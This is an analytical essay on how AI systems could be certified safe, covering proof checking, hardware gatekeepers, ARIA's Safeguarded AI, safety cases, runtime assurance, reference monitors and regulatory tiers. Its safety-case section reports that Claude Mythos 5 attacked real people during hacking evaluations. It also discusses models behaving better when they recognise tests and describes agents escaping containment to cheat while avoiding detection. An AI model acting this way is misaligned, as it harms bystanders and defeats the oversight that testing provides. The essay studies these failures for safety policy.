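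The policy covers only what the program may read, so the version with *n*/3 satisfies it even though it no longer returns the middle item.

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, small programs of 8 to 47 instructions that decide which incoming network messages an application should receive. Checking each proof took about 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, and the filters then ran roughly ten times faster than those of a standard system that checked every operation as it happened. The checker took up about five pages of code. The method worked, but these were tiny programs without loops, and the policy covered little more than memory. Necula and Lee regarded the automatic production of proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

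The recipient has to trust the safety policy as well as the checker. Necula notes in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the policy must be sound, because a faulty rule of inference could allow a valid-looking proof of something false. In a textbook chapter with the same title, Necula reports that a version for Java needed about 150 such rules. That is still far less to examine than every program anyone might submit, but a policy about harm to people would probably need many more rules.

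### Chips that run only proven software

Tegmark and Omohundro, like Russell, want to build this check into hardware. Governments would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware runs only software with a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with the approval of medicines, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. A user could not get around the rule by downloading a model and removing its safeguards, because the altered model would have no valid proof and the chip would not run it.

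Chip makers would have to build in a checker that no other software could bypass, and supply an operating system with its own proofs. The chips would need sensors to detect tampering, and would have to erase their secret keys if somebody opened them. Factories would need protection too, since a saboteur could add a hidden component during manufacture. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that Apple and Intel already sell chips with protected areas for keys and sensitive data. But they list proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack as an unsolved problem.

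All the important chip makers would have to take part, or developers would buy from those that did not. Chips already in use would remain outside the scheme for years. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, acknowledges that people can run and modify small models on inexpensive consumer hardware. He proposes also controlling the places where AI affects the world. The 2023 proposal includes DNA synthesis machines and drones that would not operate without a proof of safety, so a terrorist who found an old chip would still have to get past the controls on those machines. This makes the scheme less dependent on any one barrier, but many more manufacturers would have to take part.

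A strict version of the rule would ban today's large AI models from the new chips. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the powerful systems that eventually pass to be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They would use networks to discover knowledge and methods, then have AI convert these into ordinary programs to run instead. They argue that performance need not suffer, since the great advantage of neural networks is in learning, not in carrying out what they have learned. If this conjecture is wrong, a country that adopted the rule would give up much of what AI can do, and other countries would be tempted not to follow.

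A government could begin with properties that are easier to state. In one of the 2023 proposals, a chip works only while it keeps receiving digital tokens that soon expire, so whoever issues the tokens can shut down every system that depends on them by withholding new ones. This would give the authority one kind of control without a proof about how any model behaves, but it would not prevent harm done before anyone decided to withhold the tokens.

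### Regulating opaque models in the meantime

Until developers can supply proofs, governments have to deal with the systems already in use. Judge and colleagues would keep the usual arrangement for dangerous industries, in which an expert agency oversees companies, but adapt it to deep learning. They want policymakers to contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into provably safe designs.

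Their list of what regulation will probably need includes formal verification of how systems behave, along with licences, a single strong authority, compulsory disclosure of training data and modelling, and the power to intervene quickly. This is more practical than relying on chips alone. An agency could demand disclosures now and add proofs as they became possible, starting with narrow properties. But a licence for an opaque model would not provide the assurance that makes proof attractive, and an agency that had issued such licences for years might find it hard to withdraw them.

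### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, then the programme's director, published its original thesis in February 2024. He wanted to show by the end of the programme that an AI system behind a gatekeeper could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

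Dalrymple also had a larger, political aim. He hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade rival powers to use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He modelled this as a game in which cooperation depends on how long the safe route takes and how much money it makes along the way. He estimated that people in 2024 expected it to take 30 years and yield 3 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI, so nobody had a reason to agree to it. If the programme could change those expectations to about 13 years and 6 per cent, agreement might become rational. The figures were illustrative and the model was simplified, but they explain why a research programme was partly aimed at an international treaty or something like one.

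ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In November 2025, it abandoned the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also now thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would succeed. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

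A new thesis followed in May 2026. Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, confirms in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million has moved to the tools, and says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in total backing and is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then try to break the software. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

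This is a setback for the policy, because the people with perhaps the strongest reason to believe in an international gatekeeper rule no longer expect agreement on it in time to be useful, and they have changed their plans. Fast progress in AI is a problem for Dalrymple's original argument because it shortens the time to negotiate and raises the value of what each country would have to give up.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award before choosing a team, saying that AI was improving too quickly for a specialised effort to be worthwhile, so the cancellation is not evidence that gatekeepers fail. If AI can find proofs sooner than expected, the method may even have become easier to apply. But the cancellation also removed the planned experiment in which a learned controller with proven safety limits would have had to outperform uncertified ones in a realistic simulation. A verified firewall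 would be valuable, and attackers would test it hard, but it would not show whether such a controller can outperform uncertified ones.

Ammann's thesis also raises a doubt about how far the method can avoid relying on trust in AI. The checker makes it safe to accept a proof from an unreliable AI system, but the programme also aims to use AI to help write the specifications and world models, and no checker can verify that those describe what people want. Ammann says that the amount of help AI can give still depends on its alignment and reliability, and lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

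## The case for judging a whole safety argument, and the case for issuing no certificates yet

A proof checker cannot establish whether the specification or the world model is correct, so some safety engineers want an authority to examine the whole argument for a system's safety, including the parts that nobody can prove. Others think that no convincing argument exists yet for the most capable AI systems, and that nobody should certify them until one does.

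### A safety case for a refund agent

A safety case is a document that sets out the whole argument that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The evidence can include tests, expert judgement, records from real use, studies of a model's inner workings and formal methods. A proof therefore needs to support only one claim in the case.

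Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text, to handle refund requests. The owner wants to claim that the agent will never cause more than £10,000 of wrongful refunds in a day. The agent sends its decisions to a small payment program, which pays at most 200 refunds a day, of at most £50 each. Since 200 × £50 is £10,000, the owner can support the claim with three sub-claims.

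| Sub-claim | Evidence | Attempt at refutation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only through the payment program | An inspector found that the installation matches an approved layout | An engineer might later connect the agent to the bank to save time | The shop checks the layout every night and accepts the risk in between |
| The program never exceeds its two limits | A formal proof | The program might lose the day's count if it restarts | The proof had assumed no restarts, so the programmer fixed the fault and proved the new version |
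| Staff never make a wrongful refund because the agent asked them to | In a trial, staff turned down all 40 improper requests | Staff knew about the trial and may have taken unusual care | Unanswered |

Conformity supports the claim about the agent's connections, proof supports the claim about the program, and an ordinary experiment supports the claim about the staff. The doubt about the experiment remains, so the case is unfinished. The owner could run a better trial, require a manager to approve refunds that staff issue, or state the risk and ask the authority to accept it.

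This argument works even if the agent is dishonest or incompetent. If the owner instead claimed that the agent grants only the refunds that customers deserve, the agent would have to be honest and competent, and most of the evidence for that would come from testing the agent itself.

### What Bloomfield and Rushby demand

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first engineers to propose structured safety cases, want every step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim they support must be true too (*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2024). The refund argument doesn't meet this standard. If a delivery company can also issue refunds from the shop's account, the agent might persuade it to issue wrongful ones, so the owner needs a further sub-claim that nobody else can issue refunds from that account.

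Bloomfield and Rushby also want the argument to be indefeasible, which means nobody can think of any new information that would change the conclusion. To achieve this, reviewers record their doubts, called defeaters, and the developer must either refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk. The doubts stay in the document, so later reviewers can see which ones others have already considered. Critics can also write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion.

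A reviewer examines evidence in a similar way, asking how much a result raises confidence in a claim and whether it would support a rival claim just as well. If the refund agent makes no mistakes in 10,000 test conversations, that is strong evidence that it isn't careless. But an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce the same record, so the result doesn't distinguish that agent from an honest one.

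Bloomfield and Rushby still consider a proof that a critical defect is absent stronger in principle than statistical testing. They compare it to the argument that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That argument is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely.

Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps in the engineering of a critical system. Formal proof helps most with the seventh, verifying that the system meets its safety requirements. They say no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of that step, even though manufacturers rely mainly on code review, analysis and testing and use very little formal verification. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, automatic software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor, and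 the engineers had not dealt properly with the danger of a single sensor failing. A proof that the software met its requirements would not have exposed this.

They object that guaranteed safe AI, the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, covers only three of the eight steps: the world model, the safety specification and verification. The missing steps include finding the hazards, checking that the requirements deal with them, and assembling the overall case, which they regard as the three hardest and most likely to fail. This is a good reason to ask for more than a proof, but weaker evidence about how much AI systems need proof. Aircraft makers can manage with reviews and tests because they understand their software, and nobody understands a large neural network that well.

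General-purpose models create another problem for safety cases, because hazards depend on where a system operates. The US aviation authority, for example, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of them. A general-purpose model might end up in a hospital or a children's toy, so a safety case has no fixed setting to describe. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a supplier can update a model without the agreement of the businesses that use it.

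Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative uses in detail and putting simple, thoroughly checked guards, like the payment program, around the network. They say current tests of the networks themselves give very little confidence.

### Two readings of the same transcripts

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disagreed about evidence of the kind a safety case for an advanced model would need. In July, AISI had tested several models on hacking exercises in simulated networks, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. It found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. The attempt failed, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports no real-world harm.

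It was unclear at first whether the model had mistaken real people for part of the exercise, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute as unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Anthropic had faced the same question about similar incidents in its own evaluations and answered it too quickly. On July 30 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was a simulation.

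By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers re-ran the models from points in the original transcripts and altered the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 did not behave meaningfully differently when the evidence that the internet was real was made clearer, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of output from the incident, without the history, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

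AISI reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 in its own investigation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real outsider. With all 16 in place, the model still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it generally said that an attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. A safety case should therefore give little weight to a model's correct answers about right and wrong, since they may not predict what it does during a long task.

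The disagreement is about the models that came next. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of samples. The rates for Anthropic's later models were 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic also found a large fall in the rate at which models began the attack. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October as AISI's findings, put the rate at 83 per cent for Mythos 5 and between zero and 13 per cent for newer models, according to Brinsa's *Safe, as They See It* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company suggested better training may have contributed, and Brinsa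 adds that it doubted that awareness of being tested explained the difference. AISI was more cautious. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the newer Anthropic models' training, because those models mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of samples.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 is no better than Mythos 5, attacks in 60 per cent of the exercises it takes to be real, and never attacks when it recognises a test. It would have to recognise 199 of every 200 tests to bring its measured rate down to 0.3 per cent. That seems unlikely, so Anthropic is probably right that awareness is not the whole explanation. But awareness could still make the measured rate far too low. If the model recognised 95 per cent of the tests and attacked in 6 per cent of the rest, its measured rate would also be 0.3 per cent, and its rate in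 real use would be twenty times higher.

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, the possibility that the model recognised the test is an unrefuted defeater. An authority could accept it as a remaining risk, but could not treat the low attack rates as conclusive. It could also ask for an argument that does not depend on how the model behaves, such as one based on isolating the model from the internet.

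Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents in its own evaluations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did. A safety argument that relies on isolation therefore needs separate evidence that the isolation is in place, though an inspector can check a network connection far more easily than a model's motives.

Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that correctly works out that its targets are simulated might attack them and still leave real people alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried the attack through in 32 per cent of AISI's samples, but stated in 89 per cent that the results it was receiving were fabricated. A developer could dismiss every bad result by arguing that the model knew the test was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important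 evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are not real. This is stricter than treating good and bad results alike, and it suits a system in which the provider has to show that its product is safe.

### How much depends on the assessor

Critics of safety cases can point to this dispute. If two competent organisations read the same transcripts and differ in their confidence in the next model, a certificate will depend on which of them the authority asks. Brinsa argues that once deployment requires certification, whoever decides which evidence counts has real power, and that developers currently make that decision by default.

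Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this. They call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance, and find that people often use safety cases with too little scepticism. They propose making disagreement part of the procedure, through defeaters, counter-cases and reviewers independent of the developer. An assessor could still dismiss the doubt about test awareness, but would have to do so in writing.

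Their reply is convincing for only some arguments. In the refund case, two assessors could hardly disagree about whether 200 payments of £50 can exceed £10,000, but they could easily disagree about how much to discount a trial that staff knew about, and there is no procedure for working out the right amount. The more a case rests on tests of a model's behaviour, the more it depends on who is judging. Proof and approved designs also depend on judgement, when somebody chooses the specification or decides which features make a design safe, but people can usually settle those questions before a particular company applies for a certificate.

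Indefeasibility is also weak because reviewers can consider only the doubts that occur to them. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of problems this severe in Mythos 5. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. A review panel might have thought of one, but it might just as easily have agreed that no doubts remained.

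Assessors also need evidence that only the developer has. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for Claude Mythos Preview, resembles a safety case. It includes a threat model, a method for assessing risk, and evidence about training and about abilities such as keeping secrets. An outsider can question the reasoning in such a document but has to take much of the data on trust, and the developer itself may have missed something. Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one incident, which the company found only in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator.

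Access can also be withdrawn. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, so AISI, which had reported the July incident, could not examine the next model until it was in use. A law could fix this by making access a condition of certification. Without such a law, the developer writes the safety case, supports it with its own data and chooses who sees it.

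### What current law requires

California passed its main law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in 2025. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on AI companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies powers to check what the companies say. It requires neither an approved design nor a proof. Supporters hope this approach will produce the evidence needed for later laws. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, while the European Union gives technical standards a larger role.

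This is closest to a safety case, because the developer makes an argument and someone else may test it. But it lacks the final step, in which an authority decides whether the argument is good enough and the product stays off the market if it isn't.

SB 813, another California bill, would give a state agency until January 1, 2028 to certify independent organisations that can test advanced models. Stan (2026) reported this in *California is deciding who may verify AI* on September 5, after the bill had passed the legislature. Certifying an assessor is different from certifying a system. Two certified organisations could still disagree about test awareness, as Anthropic and AISI did, unless somebody also told them what to accept as evidence.

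Money is another threat to their independence. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the incident. A certification scheme would need another source of funds, though this arrangement doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong.

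Other proposals for outside assessment have come from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and AI companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessors are likely to have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than a company's own staff. It also warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

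Brinsa reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for certification at a summit in Dublin on October 14, 2026. Hassabis described the year's incidents as "early warning shots" and wanted a process that would keep up with the technology and stay proportionate to the risks. He also wanted to borrow practices from biology and nuclear safety and, eventually, to have an international standards body. His proposal doesn't settle what certification should be based on, since nuclear regulators use approved designs, calculations and inspections together.

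Brinsa suggests approving a model together with the actions it may take and the controls around it. An assistant that drafts emails for a person to review would need a different approval from one that sends them, even if both used the same model. If somebody discovered that a supposedly isolated agent could reach the internet, the authority would reopen the approval. The proposal fits Bloomfield and Rushby's point that safety depends on surroundings, and it would have covered the configuration error in Anthropic's evaluations.

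### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark helped to found, makes a stricter proposal in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The proposal sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out multi-step tasks without much human oversight, strongly general if it can do many things it wasn't specifically trained to do, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. The duties grow with the number of these properties that a system has.

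| Tier | Systems | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Pass safety audits by national authorities, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Win approval for an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
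| 3 | Strong in all three | Win approval for a safety and security plan | Win certification of a formal proof of cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and resistance to malicious use |
| 4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

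The institute put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in tier 1 because it is expert at one narrow task but not autonomous. It put OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, in tier 2. The models in Anthropic's incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human intervention, so today's leading systems appear to belong in tier 3. The developers of tier 3 systems would have to prove, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off.

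Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also helped to found the institute, starts from the same three properties in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues for closing the "gates" to systems that combine all three and building powerful but controllable tools instead. He would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI, and enforce the caps partly through the chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would have to guarantee safety and control before both developing and deploying them, while weaker or more specialised systems would face lighter oversight.

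He would also make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Developers of more limited and controllable systems could escape this liability, which would give companies a financial reason to stay in the lower tiers even where a regulator was slow or mistaken. Liability would deter a catastrophe less well, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

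Both proposals would apply earlier than a certificate required for sale. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in evaluations of the kind it runs before releasing a model, so a rule that applied only when a product went on the market would have come too late. But approval before training is hard to apply if developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, because nobody can be sure beforehand which tier it will belong to. A limit on computing power avoids this problem because a company can calculate the amount in advance, although the amount is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be.

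### A requirement that nobody can meet

Tier 3 amounts to a ban for now, because nobody has proved such things about this kind of system, and some critics think nobody ever could. The institute itself says that "we have no idea how to control" artificial general intelligence. Opponents can fairly complain that a rule presented as a safety standard should specify how companies can comply, and that legislators who want a ban should vote for one openly.

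Like Russell, the institute replies that companies in other industries must already show that a product is safe before selling it. A medicine stays off the market if its maker cannot show that it is safe, and nobody thinks the regulator should lower the standard because every candidate has failed. This is a good answer to the complaint that the rule would be unprecedented.

The comparison with other industries supports keeping a system off the market until there is good evidence that people can control it, but it doesn't show that the evidence has to be a mathematical proof. Medicines regulators rely on trials, and, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, aircraft makers use very little formal verification. To justify requiring proof, supporters must also argue that tests are useless against a system able to recognise them and that nobody understands networks well enough to rely on engineering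 judgement. The 2026 incidents give that argument some support. Even so, a rule that required convincing evidence of control, and let the authority decide whether anything short of proof was good enough, would fit the comparison better.

The ban would also be narrower than it sounds, because a company could move a tier 3 system into tier 2 by having a person approve each important step. That would remove the strong autonomy, and the system would then need a risk assessment instead of a proof. The institute says that more limited tools can provide almost all the benefits people expect from general AI. This may be optimistic, since much of an agent's commercial value comes from not having to supervise it.

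Customers would have the same incentive to remove the supervision. They could write a short program that approved every step automatically, turning a tier 2 model into a tier 3 system without changing the model. Regulators would have to either control how people connected and used these models or assign tiers according to what a model could do with such a program attached. The second policy is safer, but it would put most of the capable general models in tier 3, supervised or not.

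Other countries might not adopt the rule. The institute answers that an uncontrollable system most threatens the country that builds it, so any lead would be short-lived. It says governments will cooperate once they see this. But a government that thought its own engineers could keep control would not have this reason to cooperate.

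## Whether any AI design is ready to become the standard

An authority can certify that systems conform to a design only if people understand the design well enough to copy it. Engineers have such designs for the ordinary software that surrounds an AI system and can limit the damage the AI does. Designs that would make the AI itself safe are much less advanced, and most of those for general-purpose AI have been proposed but not built.

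### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a complex controller that nobody has been able to check. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, adds a monitor, a switch and a simple backup controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. The complex controller runs the system until the monitor detects that the system is close to danger, and the switch then hands control to the backup. *S3A* (2012) calls this "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists earlier uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

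Suppose a neural network flies a delivery drone that must stay inside a boundary. The monitor checks the drone's position every 0.2 seconds and switches to the backup controller once the drone has crossed a set line. The drone's top speed is 10 metres per second and the backup controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so stopping from top speed takes 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres. The drone can also fly up to 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres past the line before the next check. The line must therefore be at least 14.5 metres before the boundary.

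The distance depends on what the engineers assume about the drone and its surroundings.

| Change in the assumptions | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.5 m |
| The brakes respond 0.1 seconds late | 15.5 m |
| The measured position may be wrong by 2 metres | 16.5 m |
| The monitor checks every 0.5 seconds | 17.5 m |
| A tailwind cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared | 18.7 m |
| All four changes together | 24.7 m |

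A drone flying towards the boundary at top speed is still within the safety limits when it is 5 metres away, but it can no longer avoid crossing. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore separates states that satisfy the safety limits from recoverable states, in which the backup can still keep the system within those limits. The trigger for switching to the backup may also depend on speed. If the drone is flying at 4 metres per second and can accelerate by at most 4 metres per second squared, it needs only about 3.8 metres of clearance from the boundary.

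Runtime assurance has already saved a life. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller here was a person, but the same system could back up a neural network, because it responds only to where the aircraft is heading.

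In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the method's advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation, so even the backup could be a neural network. In their case study with groups of F-16s, the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

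### What an inspector would check

The standards organisation ASTM has published a version of this design for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) requires a safety monitor, a switch, at least one recovery function (the backup), and an input manager that checks sensor data before the other parts use it. An inspector would check that exactly one controller is in charge at any moment, that the backup is ready when the monitor selects it, and that the designer has allowed for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

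The designer must also work out where the protection applies. It covers only situations in which the monitor can detect trouble and the backup can deal with it. A drone whose monitor needs satellite positioning and whose backup can handle only moderate wind has no protection in a tunnel or a storm. F3269 requires the designer to keep the system out of such situations.

Conformity to F3269 would support the claim that the drone stays inside its boundary whatever the network does. It would not show that the drone avoids hitting people inside the boundary, unless the designer adds a monitor for that too. F3269 also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main controller. Suppose the backup fails once in every 100,000 uses, and a company has 1,000 drones. The company can expect about one backup failure a century if each drone needs its backup once a year,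 but one every ten days if each needs it ten times a day.

The design is attractive for AI because a developer can change the network without starting again. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety verification need not be repeated when the main controller changes, and ASTM expects upgrades after certification to need few changes to the certificate. This avoids having to judge how much a retrained model differs from the approved one. Regulators have taken an interest, and Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, have explained the reasoning behind the latest revision. F3269 is a published practice, but when ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted guidance for certifying commercial drones with such components.

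### Reference monitors

Computer security has a similar design for limiting what a program can do, called a reference monitor. This is software that checks each attempt by the program to read a file, send a message or do anything else the owner wants to control. The idea dates from 1972 and has three requirements: the program must be unable to bypass the monitor, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The US government's catalogue of security controls still includes these requirements, as CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows, but none of its default sets of controls does, not even the one for high-impact systems.

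*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) explains how such a monitor would handle an AI agent. Suppose an office agent may read salary records and send emails, but may not email outsiders once it has read the records. When the agent tries to send an email, the monitor holds the email and works out what state the system would be in if it were sent. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor blocks the email and tells the agent why, so it can try something else. Otherwise, the email goes out and the monitor updates its record of what has happened.

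An inspector would check the three requirements and compare the monitor's rules with the written policy. Passing the inspection would support the strong claim that the agent could not email outsiders after reading the records, even if an attacker had taken it over. Writing the rule into the agent's instructions would not support that claim. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the model receives such a rule in the same input as the untrusted text the rule is supposed to control, so that text can override it. Using a second AI model as the monitor has a similar weakness, because that model also reads text the agent controls.

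The monitor also has to identify what each action does. This is easy if the agent can only press a button marked "send email", but many agents type commands into a terminal, where one short line may start a program that copies files and uploads them. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor that runs the command on a temporary copy of the files, tracks what it does and holds its network requests. The monitor then translates this behavior into simple actions, such as reading, copying and uploading, and applies a formally verified policy to them.

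### Harm that instruments cannot measure

Runtime assurance and reference monitors both work best when ordinary equipment can measure the danger. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that must stay within a block of airspace, where a conventional navigation system can tell whether it is about to leave. But a self-driving car has to avoid pedestrians, and it usually needs AI to recognise them. If a guard relies on the same AI, it can miss a pedestrian that the car has also missed.

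In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same description of the road would have had the same problem. A simple radar brake avoids this problem but detects much less, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

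Dangerous language may have no property that an instrument can measure. "The house is empty until Sunday" is useful to a neighbour who waters the plants, but dangerous if a burglar reads it. A guard can search for the words, but judging whether they are dangerous requires knowing who will read them and why. If another language model makes that judgement, the authority has to assess that model as well.

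A purchase is slightly easier to monitor because it has a price and a payee. A monitor can limit the loss by restricting an agent to £50 a day and to shops on a list, but it cannot check whether the owner wanted the goods. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor often cannot specify the owner's intent in advance, so it must err towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 purchases are wrongful, and the monitor recognises 95 per cent of those but also blocks 5 per cent of good ones. It would stop nine or ten wrongful purchases and about 500 good ones, and many owners would soon turn it off.

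Proving the monitor correct doesn't remove this difficulty. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026) has a core with machine-checked proofs, but it cannot enforce a rule that somebody forgot to write. If an attacker has changed an address in a trusted directory, the monitor will follow its rules and still let the agent write to the attacker.

### Scientist AI

Since a guard cannot recognise every harm, some researchers want to change the AI itself. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, proposes Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would predict what will happen without pursuing goals of its own. In September 2026, he and his co-authors noted in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. They suspect that this behaviour comes from training AI to imitate people and then rewarding it for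 answers that people like.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. The first step is to relabel the training data. If a company's press release says its drug is safe, the data would record that the company said so on a certain date and leave open whether the drug is safe. A network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given everything in the data. Its training must never reward it for what happens after people receive its answers. A second network, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements that help the Predictor with a hard question, as a sketch of a proof helps a mathematician judge a conjecture.

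Ordinary software around the Predictor queries it for the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer being released, and withholds the answer if release would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. Suppose the factor is 3. An answer that raised the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would be withheld. One that raised it from 10 to 20 per cent would be released, because the odds would rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of only 2.25. An authority would probably also want a limit on the probability itself.

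The guardrail is useless if the Predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that does so dangerously. Causing the harm would take coordinated errors across many questions, and since training doesn't reward such errors, they could arise only by accident. If the harm required 20 errors, each independent of the others and with a probability of 1 in 10, the probability of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a single flaw, such as overlooking any harm caused by a software update, could produce all 20 at once. The theorem assumes that such dangerous flaws are rare among the networks that training might produce, and only experiments can show whether they are.

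An inspector could search the training records for forbidden rewards, which would exclude systems trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The data would be harder to check, because Bengio and colleagues state what the relabelling must achieve but have no finished method for it. Even full conformity would not prevent honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and somebody could still build the Predictor into an agent.

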